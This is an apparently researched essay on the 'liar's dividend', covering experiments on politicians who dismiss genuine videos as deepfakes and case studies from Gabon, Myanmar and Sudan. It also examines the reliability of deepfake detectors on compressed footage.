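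In early 2024, researchers showed participants in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring and pausing while speaking. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic representative in Connecticut. Participants imagined coming across the video on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 182 participants, with an average age of 30, of whom 62.6% were students.

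Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. They also rated whether the video was technically manipulated, from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided.

| Politician and response | Leadership ability | Video manipulated? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phelan, deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Phelan, apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Comey, deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |
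| Comey, apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |

The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by more than a point, or about one standard deviation. This effect is several times larger than any Schiff and colleagues found, even for text.

Grohmann and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the deepfake claim's effect on leadership ratings came from making participants think the video was fake. Participants who read the claim scored 0.94 points higher on the manipulation scale, and each point on that scale was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.2 points, roughly a sixth of the total effect of 1.22. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers did not randomly assign people to think the video was fake. Participants who had warmed to Phelan for other reasons might have been more willing to suspect the video.

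The apology probably explains much of the remaining advantage. Both politicians slurred their speech, which can have causes other than drink, but an apology removes that doubt even for viewers inclined to be charitable. Apologising for an offensive remark reveals much less to people who have just read the remark in full. This may be why the choice of comparison mattered less in the American text experiments, where the appeal to uncertainty gained 0.17 standard deviations over silence and 0.10 over an apology.

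The German experiment had no group that saw the video without a response from the politician, so it can't show whether the deepfake claim helped the politicians or the apology hurt them. Grohmann and colleagues recommend adding such a group in future work. They chose an apology because it was the customary response to being caught on video before deepfakes. That seems fair for a state legislator, but a government accused of shooting protesters is more likely to say nothing or censor the footage, so silence is the relevant comparison for an autocracy. Schiff and colleagues compared denial with silence and found a gain from denial in only one of four tests with video.

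The participants also could not vote for either politician and had no history with them, so they had little to judge them by except a short clip and a statement. Germans might react differently to a German minister they had disliked for years. Grohmann and colleagues did not test whether partisanship or general scepticism changes the effect.

Even so, the column on manipulation shows how much doubt had built up around video by 2024. Participants who read Phelan's apology, in which he accepted responsibility for what his video showed, were still unsure on average whether it had been altered. Their mean rating was 4.09, almost exactly "undecided".

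As in the American studies, the deepfake claim did not significantly change trust in the media. People who thought the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and distrust of the media could just as well have made them suspect the video.

### When someone else makes the accusation

Someone other than the person in a video can also call it fake, as a state does when it discredits a recording of its critics. A Dutch experiment by Hameleers and Marquart (2023), *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, is closer to that situation, and it had the control group that the German experiment lacked. All 788 participants watched a real video in which Frans Timmermans, a senior member of the European Commission, spoke about the European Union's climate plan. Some then read a fabricated fact-check. One version said that the video contained inaccurate claims,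 and another said that the climate lobby had used AI to make Timmermans say things he never said.

Both versions of the fact-check made the genuine video less credible than it was to people who saw no fact-check, and the effect was still there three days later. Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder accusation of inaccuracy, yet it damaged the video's credibility about as much. An accuser can apparently raise suspicion about a recording with a story that many people doubt. In a pretest with 108 people, the deepfake accusation scored only 3.30 out of 7 for credibility, but the video was still rated lower with the accusation (3.78) than without it (4.37).

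Hameleers and Marquart expected the accusations to work best on people who thought climate change was not urgent. In the first round, however, the people most sympathetic to Timmermans's message lost the most confidence in the video. People who already distrusted the message may have had little confidence to lose. The same could happen in an autocracy when the state discredits footage from activists, since the people who care most about the footage may also be the most anxious not to be fooled.

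The accusations did not change support for the climate plan itself. Dutch people have argued about climate policy for decades, so a doubtful video was unlikely to change their views much. People who have already made up their minds about a government's violence might be similarly unaffected by a disputed clip.

### Doubt and the demand for a trusted newspaper

General doubt about images can spread without anyone claiming that a real image is fake. In the online experiment *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), information about generative AI made people less inclined to believe the news. How they respond to that doubt depends on what other sources they have. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) studied this response in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, working with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper whose readers they could follow after the experiment ended.

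In February and March 2025, 17,199 people took one of two short quizzes on the newspaper's site. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were generated with AI. The other used similar pictures and asked which countries they were taken in. On average, people answered 28% of the questions correctly in the AI quiz and 88% in the country quiz.

People who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation and trusted every news source a little less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. But their daily visits to the newspaper rose by about 2.5% over the next three days, and about a third fewer of them cancelled their subscriptions over five months. The researchers could link about 6,000 participants to their reading and subscription records.

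Campante and colleagues' explanation is based on relative quality. Suppose AI adds the same amount of error, Δ, to every outlet's reporting, but a trustworthy outlet can check its material and reduce the added error to αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Readers then have reason to trust that outlet less than before, because its reporting is less reliable, but also to read it more, because the alternatives have become even less reliable. Only outlets that are trustworthy enough gain in this way.

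These readers were already very loyal. About 94% of the quiz-takers were subscribers, and those who took the quiz about countries rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.91 out of 3, compared with 0.26 for TikTok. Heavy readers accounted for roughly three quarters of the extra visits, and light readers did not visit more often. The change in attitudes may also have been brief. In an updated version, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report that a February 2026 survey of a different, smaller sample found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust. In a second trial in autumn 2025, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the same researchers sent some of about 150,000 subscribers an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos.

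### Where the denier controls the news

In the American experiment, every participant assigned to the fact-check saw it immediately after the denial, under the name of an organisation that described itself as nonpartisan. Few people would have found it for themselves. At the end of the survey, fewer than 2% of participants clicked on links about spotting fake news and deepfakes. In a tightly controlled information environment, an honest fact-checker may be blocked or in prison, and the state can publish its own fact-checks. The Dutch experiment suggests that a fabricated fact-check can damage the credibility of a genuine video even in a country where most people trust established news sources.

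The experimenters also had everyone see or read the evidence before the denial. An autocracy can reverse this order, so that people hear on television that a fake is going around and come across the video later, if at all. It can also repeat the denial for weeks. Schiff and colleagues think the dividend may be larger when politicians and media organisations amplify a denial together. Grohmann and colleagues wonder whether repeated claims eventually lose credibility and hurt the person making them. An experiment with a single denial can't show which effect would be stronger in an autocracy, where there is plenty of both amplification and repetition.

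Participants in these experiments knew little about the track records of the deniers, who were retired politicians or strangers. Citizens of an autocracy may have decades of official denials to judge by, so the experiments probably overstate how much a notorious liar can gain by issuing a denial himself. The Dutch accusation, which did not come from the person it protected, may better indicate what he could gain through someone who appears independent.

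Participants could also answer honestly without risk. A person in a dictatorship who tells a survey that he doubts a video may actually doubt it, or he may just be avoiding trouble. None of these researchers measured whether people would forward the video or join a protest, which is what the government most wants to know.

The German subscribers could turn to their newspaper when they began to doubt what they saw. In an autocracy, the closest substitute may be a foreign broadcaster or a newspaper in exile, but the behavior of the students in Beijing who left their free VPNs unused suggests that many people would not look for such an outlet without encouragement. Others already have an outlet they trust. People can't observe an outlet's accuracy, so they rely on how accurate they think it is. Most of the strong Putin supporters in Shirikov's survey trusted state television, and if they responded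 to doubt as the German subscribers did, they would watch more of it.

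## Gabon, 2018–2019: a genuine presidential video that many took for a fake

Most of the experiments dealt with people who disown a genuine recording of themselves. In Gabon, in Central Africa, the government published a genuine recording of its president, and his critics called it a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later. Their own statements don't support the explanation, often given in writing on deepfakes, that they acted because they thought the video was synthetic.

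### Ten weeks of official statements

President Ali Bongo fell ill on 24 October 2018 while visiting Saudi Arabia for an investment conference, and went into hospital in Riyadh. Four days later his spokesman, Ike Ngouoni, blamed severe fatigue after months of hard work. According to BusinessGhana's *Gabon president recovering in hospital* (2018), he also warned people about fake news on the president's health and promised regular updates. The next day VOA carried a Reuters report in which a medical source and a diplomatic source said Bongo had suffered a stroke, which Ngouoni denied.

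On 11 November the presidency conceded that the illness was serious. Africanews (2018) reported that the new statement mentioned bleeding that had required medical care, but still no stroke. The vice-president confirmed the stroke on 9 December, so the public learned three weeks before the New Year's address that the presidency had denied something true.

People also had older reasons for suspicion. Bongo's family had ruled since 1967, and The East African's *Gabon presidency admits leader Bongo seriously ill* (2018) recalls the secrecy around the death of his father, Omar Bongo, in 2009. The government had a motive to lie. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video*, which brought the affair to an international audience in March 2019, explains that the constitution required the head of the Senate to take over from a president who was unfit to govern, with an election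 to follow within 60 days. Bongo had won only narrowly in 2016, amid deadly violence and allegations of fraud, and had not designated a successor.

In the two months after the stroke, the presidency released one photograph and two silent videos. Some critics decided that the few available images showed body doubles, according to Gizmodo. On 21 December, opposition parties wrote to the prime minister asking for a medical committee to check on the president, Yabiladi's *Gabonese President Ali Bongo reassures his people about his health via Rabat* reports.

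### The address and the forensic evidence

Bongo recorded his New Year's address in Rabat, Morocco, where he had been convalescing since late November. In the address, which lasted about two minutes, he sat at a table that hid his lower body and told viewers that, as they could see, he was better. Ngouoni called the speech "proof that President Ali Bongo is fully recovered", according to Mail & Guardian's *Bongo speaks for first time after stroke* (2019). In an interview printed beside the text of the address in L'Union's *Discours de présentation des vœux à la Nation* (2019), he insisted that the president had not been trying to convince anybody of anything, but then cited the address as proof that the presidency had been right about Bongo's recovery all along.

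Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo in the two previous presidential elections, thought the video was a deepfake. He told Mother Jones that Bongo's face and eyes looked immobile, "almost suspended above his jaw", and that the eyes moved out of time with the jaw. Other critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the usual rate, and took this as a sign of forgery. They also thought he spoke differently than in earlier recordings.

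Viewers disagreed about how well Bongo spoke. The Mail & Guardian report describes his delivery as seemingly effortless. A Politico article excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty* (2019) says he mumbled through parts of the speech and that his right arm was strangely immobile. In The Ballot's interview *Don't Trust Your Eyes, Don't Trust Your Ears*, Julie Owono, who led the digital rights organisation Internet Without Borders, said she found the video suspicious partly because he did not stutter, as people often do after a stroke. Since both his apparent difficulties and his apparent fluency aroused suspicion, someone who already expected a deception could have found evidence for it in almost any performance.

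Mother Jones consulted Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist then at Dartmouth College, and Deeptrace, a company that detected fake videos, but neither would give a definitive verdict. Farid compared the address with other videos of Bongo and said that something didn't look right. Deeptrace did not believe it was a deepfake. Six months later, Deeptrace's report *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) stated that subsequent forensic analysis had found no signs of manipulation, but it did not say who had carried out the analysis or how. Heavy compression can also hide the traces of an edit, as Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* points out, so the lack of such signs does not prove that the video was unaltered.

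A stroke could account for much of what people noticed, since strokes often weaken one side of the body and affect the face and speech. Marc Ona Essangui, an environmental activist, believed the government was hiding how ill Bongo was, but he thought the man in the video was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the differences. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery. These explanations are more convincing than forgery, especially as Bongo appeared in person in the following months and still seemed unwell. A government faking the video would presumably have made him look healthier, although the software of 2018 might not have been good enough.

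Even a perfect forensic test would have shown only whether someone had altered the pictures. It could not have ruled out a body double, and it would have revealed little about Bongo's health. The video cut between two camera angles, so it may not have been a single take. An editor could have removed long pauses or failed attempts without AI, and the result would still have been a genuine video that made the president look fitter than he was.

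### What the soldiers said

Early on 7 January 2019, a small group of soldiers seized the national radio and television station in the capital, Libreville. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, belonged to the Republican Guard, the unit that protects the president. He read out a statement, and Financial Afrik (2019) published the full text in French.

Ondo Obiang said the address was supposed to end the debate about Bongo's health but had "reinforced doubts" about his capacity to govern. He accused those clinging to power of treating Bongo as an object by putting him on show when he was sick and had lost several of his physical and mental faculties. He called the speech a sorry spectacle that shamed Gabon before the world.

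He thought the government was exploiting a sick president, and he treated the video as evidence of the illness. This complaint makes sense only if the man on screen really was Bongo. He spoke of manipulation and theatrics, which some readers might take as a claim that the video was a deepfake, but he never called it synthetic or the man in it an impostor.

Much of the statement had nothing to do with the video. Ondo Obiang blamed the regime for killing young people after the 2016 election and senior officers for failing to defend the nation. At their trial in 2021, the accused gave another reason. According to AFP's *Alleged Gabonese putschists accuse brother of president* (2021), they said they had acted to stop a putsch by Frédéric Bongo, the president's brother, who had headed the most powerful intelligence service. L'Union (2021) relays a second-hand account of Ondo Obiang's testimony,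 in which he described weapons movements and mercenaries in the country after the stroke. The defendants faced life in prison and had good reason to present themselves as loyal, so they may not have been more honest in court than in their broadcast. Still, neither report of the trial mentions a fake video.

The popular version is different. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* states flatly that the military "believed the video was a fake", and *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the technology, repeats that the coup's leaders claimed it was a deepfake. The story probably grew out of more careful accounts. Ajder and colleagues wrote only that the soldiers had cited the video's odd appearance as proof that something was wrong with the president, which is fair. But they put this directly after Moubamba's allegation, so readers could easily conflate the two.

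Owono gave the story more support when she told The Ballot that the plotters had said they did not recognise the man on television as the president. That contradicts the statement they read out, and her own organisation had earlier quoted its passage about the sick man correctly. She also recalled that the plotters were killed after their arrest, but security forces shot two of them dead during the attempt, and in 2021 a court sentenced Ondo Obiang and two others to 15 years in prison, as MyJoyOnline reports.

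### How much the rumour added

The soldiers had watched a president who looked ill and concluded that he was too ill to govern, a complaint that would have made as much sense if deepfakes did not exist. The Conversation (2019) published an analysis by researchers who forecast coups, which explained the attempt in much the same way and did not mention deepfakes. Their models had put Gabon among the countries in sub-Saharan Africa least likely to have a coup that year. The researchers thought the leadership vacuum had raised the risk, and noted that the deaths of leaders had set off coups in Togo in 2005, Guinea in 2008 and Guinea-Bissau in 2012.

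MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019) makes the weaker claim that the idea of deepfakes had accelerated a crisis already under way. This could be true, but the evidence is thin. Nobody surveyed the Gabonese about the video, so the claim that many took it for a fake is a guess based on social media and activists' impressions. The timing is also uncertain. Internet Without Borders says that the news site Gabon Review asked in January 2019 whether the video was a deepfake, but does not say whether this was before or after the coup attempt.

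The rumour probably mattered more to people who thought Bongo was dead. A video of a sick man is poor evidence that he can govern but strong evidence that he is alive, unless the viewer thinks it may be fake. The deepfake rumour gave these people a reason to keep believing he was dead after apparently seeing him speak. Even they did not really need AI to doubt the video, since critics had dismissed earlier images as body doubles. The rumour also gave his opponents material. In a Radiolab episode, Adler (2019) followed a group of them who trolled Bongo from afar with tweets and videos that played on the uncertainty.

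Doubts about the president did not bring many people onto the streets. Ondo Obiang told people across the country to wake their neighbours and occupy airports and public buildings. About 300 people gathered outside the broadcaster and others marched in support of Bongo's rival from 2016, according to the Egmont Institute's *Tensions running high in Gabon*, and police soon dispersed both groups. The authorities cut off the internet for 28 hours. The same article cites a survey in which only one in ten citizens was satisfied with the status quo but a large majority rejected military rule. The plotters were few and junior, and they did not control the Republican Guard's weapons. A more widely believed video would probably have made little difference to the outcome.

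### Nobody to vouch for the president

In the earlier example of an ailing leader, a genuine video did little to reassure viewers who thought the state would readily fake one. A government in that position needs a witness its critics believe, but Gabon's government had spent the autumn punishing those most likely to fill that role.

In early November the newspaper L'Aube asked why Bongo's absence had not triggered the constitution's rules on a vacant presidency. The media regulator suspended the paper for three months (CIVICUS Monitor, *Media regulator HAC suspends several media outlets*, 2018) and banned its editor from working as a journalist for six. A spokeswoman for the regulator said it was not for the media or anyone else to offer "dangerous" interpretations (AFP, *Newspaper suspended for saying Gabon on ‘autopilot’*). The authorities also banned a Cameroon-based television station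 that had reported that Bongo was dead.

That report was false, and a government might reasonably want to correct it. But if L'Aube's reporters had met Bongo in Rabat and written that he was alive, they would have been far more credible than Ngouoni, because everyone knew they had no wish to flatter the president. As in Gehlbach and Sonin's model, readers had little reason to believe good news about the president's health from papers that were not free to print bad news.

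The sanctions continued after the coup attempt. In August 2019 a journalist for Radio France Internationale reported that Bongo had not stood to salute the troops at an independence day ceremony. The regulator withdrew the journalist's accreditation for two months, according to Daily Monitor's *Gabon suspends journalist for questioning Bongo's health*. On 2 September the authorities threatened Bloomberg with legal action after it revealed that Bongo was in hospital in Britain. Internet Without Borders, which reported the threat, also found that the government had censored almost all the online news sites that criticised the secrecy about his health. These measures help to explain why people continued to doubt the address, but they came too late to have caused the initial doubts.

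The government could not convincingly prove that the president was alive without letting independent doctors examine him, and they might have declared him unfit and forced an election. By September 2019 the government had blocked the opposition's attempts to obtain an independent assessment, according to *Controversy over health of Gabon's Bongo will persist* (2019). Doubts about leaders' videos arose again in the 2026 war with Iran.

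### Alive, but fit to govern?

Bongo returned to Libreville on 15 January 2019 to swear in a new government. The ceremony was closed to the media and the public, and he flew back to Morocco that evening. By March the presidency was denying that a clone or lookalike had replaced him. Ngouoni argued in Africanews (2019) that Bongo had been there in person and that people had approached him and seen him for themselves. Their accounts were better evidence than another video, but everyone else still had to trust the people who had been close enough to see him.

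His public appearances later that year, including the independence day ceremony in August, should have convinced most people that he was alive. But late in 2019 Owono told Politico that some people still thought an impostor might be running the country.

No independent examination settled whether Bongo was fit to govern. He remained president until 30 August 2023, when officers of the presidential guard deposed him hours after the election commission had declared him the winner of a third term, according to USIP's *What to Know About Gabon's Coup*. Soon afterwards a video appeared in which Bongo, under house arrest, asked friends around the world to "make noise". This time, a communications company that had worked for the presidency during the election confirmed to the BBC that the video was real, according to MyJoyOnline.

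## Myanmar, 2021: a televised confession and detectors that disagreed

Myanmar's military seized power on 1 February 2021 and arrested the country's elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, along with many senior members of her party, the National League for Democracy. One of them, Yangon region chief minister Phyo Min Thein, appeared on military television seven weeks later and said he had bribed Aung San Suu Kyi. As in Gabon, many viewers thought the video was a deepfake. This time they also had software that seemed to confirm it, though the result was probably wrong.

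### The broadcast

The military played the recording and alleged electoral fraud at a televised news conference on 23 March, according to Deccan Herald's *Myanmar military airs allegations of bribery against Aung San Suu Kyi*. Phyo Min Thein said he visited Suu Kyi's home three times in 2017 and 2018, each time leaving his driver and secretary in the car and taking in a bag of cash and gold. Eleven Myanmar's *Myanmar's SAC airs confession video of former Yangon Chief Minister* (2021) gives the total as $600,000 and about 11 kilograms of gold, which he said he paid for her support and protection.

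KrASIA's *Did Myanmar's military deepfake a minister's corruption confession?* reports that the historian Thant Myint-U, who had met the minister dozens of times, wrote on Twitter that the voice didn't sound like him at all, and that a journalist who had interviewed the minister agreed. In Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?*, viewers complain that his lips did not match the words and that his movements seemed to repeat. One viewer told Tech Monitor that his mouth and eyes moved but his body and hands stayed still.

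Sam Gregory of WITNESS told KrASIA that people suspected either a face swap, which would have put Phyo Min Thein's face on someone else, or a lip-sync dub. The dub, which fitted the complaints better, would have altered his lips and lower face to match an impostor's voice.

A simpler explanation was that Phyo Min Thein was a prisoner, apparently reading from a script in a bare room, and that fear can stiffen a face and change a voice.

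### Two detectors and a court appearance

Viewers uploaded the video to Deepware, a free website that checks for deepfakes, and shared the results widely. KrASIA reported that the site gave a 90% chance of a deepfake. Tech Monitor later reported 98%, perhaps because people had uploaded different copies. The detection company Sensity, which had examined Ali Bongo's address under its earlier name, Deeptrace, reached the opposite conclusion. Forensic experts whom WITNESS consulted could not be sure.

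The day after the broadcast, Gregory was already inclined to think the video showed a forced confession. He told Coconuts that compression probably accounted for the odd details in the picture. But he also thought the broadcaster might have kept the quality low to hide a fake, and the voice still puzzled him. He was much firmer in MediaCommons' *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*, where he called the video a forced confession and not a digital forgery. *TRIED*, by his colleagues anlen and Wojciak, also cites it as authentic footage that online detectors wrongly flagged. Neither work describes a new test of the video, and both come from the same organisation, so they are weaker evidence than their wording suggests.

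Phyo Min Thein's court testimony at the start of October 2021 is better evidence. He "testified the same thing as in the video", Suu Kyi's lead lawyer said, according to Myanmar Now's *Former NLD chief minister testifies against Suu Kyi in corruption case*. He kept his head down and spoke so softly that lawyers had to ask him to speak up, which makes it a little less strange that he had sounded unlike himself on television.

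The military had little reason to fake the March video, because it had held him since the coup and could have forced him to say the same words on camera. It could still have faked the video and forced him to repeat the story later.

### How compression misleads a detector

Most deepfake detectors are neural networks trained on many examples of genuine and fake faces. They look for small flaws that forgery software tends to leave, such as poor blending where a swapped face meets the hair or neck, odd reflections in the eyes, or skin that lacks the tiny changes caused by a pulse. The detector's output is a score based on these flaws.

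Video compression makes files smaller by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. It divides the picture into blocks, simplifies each one, and reuses parts of earlier frames that have hardly changed. At low quality, skin becomes unnaturally smooth, hard edges appear between blocks, and a man's shoulders and cheeks may freeze while his lips keep moving. Compression could account for much of what viewers noticed in the confession.

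Compression can hide a fake by erasing the flaws that would have revealed it. The detector in *D2Fusion* (2025) caught certain fakes in high-quality video but missed them after heavy compression, when it focused on unaltered parts of the picture. Compression can also make a genuine face look fake, because the smooth skin and hard edges it produces resemble the flaws the detector was trained to find. Low resolution makes both errors more likely because it leaves fewer pixels of the face.

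A video degrades as people share it. Social media platforms compress each upload again, and someone may film a screen and post that recording. The military had played the Myanmar recording at a televised news conference, so the copies that viewers tested had probably been through several rounds of compression.

A score of 98% means roughly that the footage looked much more like the fakes the detector was trained on than like the genuine videos, not that there is a 98% chance of forgery. If none of those genuine videos resembled a blurry Burmese broadcast, a high score is weak evidence that the broadcast was fake. Experts who worked with anlen and Wojciak found that the datasets behind popular detectors consisted largely of white faces, and that the detectors were more likely to label the faces of people who weren't white as fake.

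### Detectors since 2021

Newer detectors still perform poorly on this kind of footage. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on material that people had circulated in 2024, in 52 languages. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, which is 50% for random guessing. The AUC of leading open-source video detectors was half what it had been on older tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

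*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors in September 2025 on 173 political videos from social media, 141 of them fake. Some of the genuine videos were included because people had called them deepfakes, so the test resembles the Myanmar case, although most of the material was American. One free AI model labeled every video fake and was right 81.5% of the time. The three commercial video detectors were less accurate, ranging from 45% to 77%.

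The detectors also made different kinds of errors. The published rates imply that the detector AI or Not labelled 19 of the 32 genuine videos fake and missed 24 of the 141 fakes. Hive Moderation flagged only 3 genuine videos but missed 93 fakes, although the paper's commentary describes Hive's errors the other way round, which doesn't fit its own figures. GPT-5, a general-purpose chatbot model, flagged 2 genuine videos and missed 52 fakes. Detectors with such different error patterns will often disagree about the same video, as Deepware and Sensity did, and a user who sees only one result cannot know which kind of error to expect. These comparisons are rough because there were only 32 genuine videos, and both detectors and forgeries have changed in the year since.

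Experts with better tools also often fail to reach a reliable result. In 2023 WITNESS began taking cases through its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and human rights groups with forensic specialists. According to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, 36% of the cases produced no reliable result, for reasons such as poor quality or unsuitable training data. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of test material with a separate label for cases the specialists could not resolve. In Myanmar, a detector that could report an inconclusive result would have been more useful than one that gave a confident score.

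### Who can get a video checked

Journalists in Myanmar had a detector in 2021 but no expert to explain its result. WITNESS concluded from this that freely available detectors are more dangerous than useful when people have no help interpreting the results. Limiting good detectors to approved organisations would make it harder for forgers to use them to test and improve their fakes, but someone would have to choose the organisations. Participants in WITNESS discussions in Brazil and Africa warned against assuming that a country's main media companies are trusted or independent of the government.

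The Rapid Response Force supplies some of the expertise that was missing in 2021. Northwestern University has also offered journalists a free detection service since July 2024, though the users that Roca and colleagues name are mostly large international outlets such as the BBC and CNN. Local reporters face more obstacles, among which anlen and Wojciak list subscription fees, poor internet connections, software that requires programming skills, and unclear rules on what happens to sensitive footage after it is uploaded. Those unclear rules could seriously worry a reporter hiding from the military.

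*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports that detectors were less accurate on recordings in Khmer and in Libyan dialects of Arabic because their training data lacked those languages. Specialists who didn't know the local language sometimes had to rely on the software alone and could not spot its mistakes. Specialists also found it much harder to prove a recording genuine than to prove one fake.

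### An authentic file and a true statement

As with Bongo's address, even a perfect forensic test could not have settled the matter. It would have shown that Phyo Min Thein said those words, but not whether he said them freely or whether Suu Kyi had taken the gold. Provenance data would have added little, since nobody doubted that the recording came from the military.

The circumstances of his detention were much more revealing. One of Suu Kyi's lawyers told The Irrawaddy that Phyo Min Thein, under cross-examination on 8 October, said he had spent nearly nine months in an interrogation camp. He could not remember the dates of the payments, although in the video he had given the months of two visits, and he acknowledged that nobody had found the gold or the dollars in Suu Kyi's possession. The lawyer was hardly neutral, but anyone could check the observation in Eleven Myanmar's *Fmr. Yangon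 Chief minister Phyo Min Thein yet to be charged* (2021) that the authorities had not charged him. He had said on television that he paid $600,000, and paying a bribe is a crime in Myanmar, as is taking one. The authorities had charged many of the party's other chief ministers.

A coerced statement can still be true, but it is weak evidence because the prisoner would probably make it whether or not it was true. Eleven Myanmar describes a series of controversies over land, buses and loans during Phyo Min Thein's time in office, though he had once had three of its journalists arrested, which gave it little reason to be kind to him.

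The model of belief from the shooting example can show how much this matters. Suppose a viewer thinks it 20% likely that Suu Kyi took the bribes. If a free man were 50 times as likely to make this confession when it was true as when it was false, it would raise her estimate to 93%. If a prisoner would make it 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, her estimate would rise only to 22%. If she thought the video was a deepfake that the military would have made in either case, her estimate would stay at 20%. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that someone who recognised the coercion had almost as much reason to discount the confession as someone who thought it was a deepfake.

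Detectors can also mislead people when they pick up real edits. Wojciak and anlen describe a video from Georgia, in the Caucasus, that prosecutors had presented as evidence against protesters. A detector found signs of AI, but the experts concluded that it had reacted to blurred sections and a red circle added to draw attention to part of the picture. These edits didn't show that anyone had faked the events.

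### What the disbelief cost the junta

The deepfake rumour probably lost the junta very little support. It could make a large difference only to people who would otherwise have believed the confession was voluntary. Those were mostly the military's own supporters, who had the least reason to believe the rumour. Everyone else could see a prisoner accusing his leader on his captors' television channel. By then the security forces had killed at least 250 people since the coup, according to a monitoring group cited by KrASIA. Nobody appears to have surveyed viewers, so this assessment of the rumour's effect is based on how they probably reasoned.

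The rumour that the video was a deepfake may have weakened it as a show of strength. Huang's theory of propaganda suggests that even an unbelievable confession can intimidate people, because it shows what the military can make a senior politician do. A deepfake shows much less, since the politician may have refused to confess. Someone also used an app to make Phyo Min Thein's face bob along to a song. Gregory noticed that many people in Myanmar wanted the video to be fake, perhaps partly because that would have meant Phyo Min Thein had not betrayed Suu Kyi. But Gregory also feared that the habit of calling videos fake would help the military dismiss footage of its own abuses.

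Phyo Min Thein testified in court in person, so the prosecution did not need the video or the public's belief in his account. The court sat behind closed doors, and the authorities barred Suu Kyi's lawyers from speaking to the press. On 27 April 2022 the court sentenced her to five years in prison for taking bribes from him, in a case that rested largely on his testimony, according to JURIST's *Myanmar court sentences Aung San Suu Kyi to 5 years for corruption* (2022).

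If the junta also hoped to ruin Aung San Suu Kyi's reputation, it failed. *Myanmar court sentences former leader Aung San Suu Kyi to 5 years* (Peck, 2022) reports that she was still immensely popular at home when the court convicted her. One scholar told Peck that only the junta's courts and the military's supporters would find the charges credible. Her popularity did not get her released, and with other convictions her sentence came to 27 years.

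People still doubt what state television says about Aung San Suu Kyi. In April 2026 it announced that she had moved from prison to house arrest, which her son called a "calculated gesture", according to Michigan Public's *Myanmar junta says Suu Kyi moved to house arrest, doubts linger* (2026). In November he spoke to her by telephone for the first time in five years. Euronews' *Son of Myanmar's imprisoned former leader questions junta's motives* (2026) reports that he was relieved but questioned why the military had allowed the call.

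## Sudan, 2023–2024: denials rejected and a living general declared dead

In Gabon and Myanmar, one government controlled the television station, and most of the doubters were its opponents. In Sudan, the army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group under General Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. The two men had led a coup together in 2021. Since the war began, both sides and many ordinary Sudanese have called real recordings fake.

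### Rival propagandists

Neither side can keep the other's version of events from the public. Sudan Tribune's *Disinformation and deepfakes emerge as silent killers in Sudan’s digital war* (2026) describes a pro-army network based in Port Sudan, with friendly online newspapers and more than 1,500 WhatsApp groups, and an RSF network that does much of its technical work abroad.

Speaking freely and checking facts are still dangerous. Mohamed's *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2025), drawing on DFRLab's *Sudan’s precarious information environment and the fight for democracy* (2023), describes a cybercrime law that punishes false information intended to "diminish the prestige of the state" with four years in prison, flogging or both. Since the war began, journalists have faced arrest, exile and death, according to EUAA's *Security incidents and civilian deaths estimates* (2025), and internet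 blackouts have made abuses harder to monitor.

Beam Reports, the only Sudanese organisation in Meta's fact-checking programme, published about 40 investigations between May and July 2025, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Researchers cited by Darfur24 counted 6,348 manipulative posts in September and October that year. Those posts drew only about seven reactions each, so the number of posts is a poor guide to their influence. Some readers also call fact-checkers biased whenever a correction hurts their own side.

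### Ardol's leaked conversation

In July 2023 a recording circulated of the politician Mubarak Ardol talking privately with other political figures. In it he mocked the army's leader and seemed willing to accept any offer from the RSF, according to African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan*. In a "joint public statement" on X, Ardol said his opponents had made the recording with AI, using samples of the speakers' voices publicly available online. He added that it was now easy to imitate even the voices of the dead, apparently alluding to the rumour that Hemedti had been killed.

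Eilaf Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments under the statement. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of it, 2.9% expressed uncertainty, and 1.9% (two comments) expressed belief.

Mohamed also recorded up to three reasons for each sceptical comment. The most common, at 35.2% of all reasons, was that AI could not have produced the recording. About 45 of the 96 sceptical commenters gave this reason, based on the published percentages. One had noticed a GPS device in the background and two moments when voices overlapped. Others pointed to inside jokes and local slang, and some had tested what AI tools could do.

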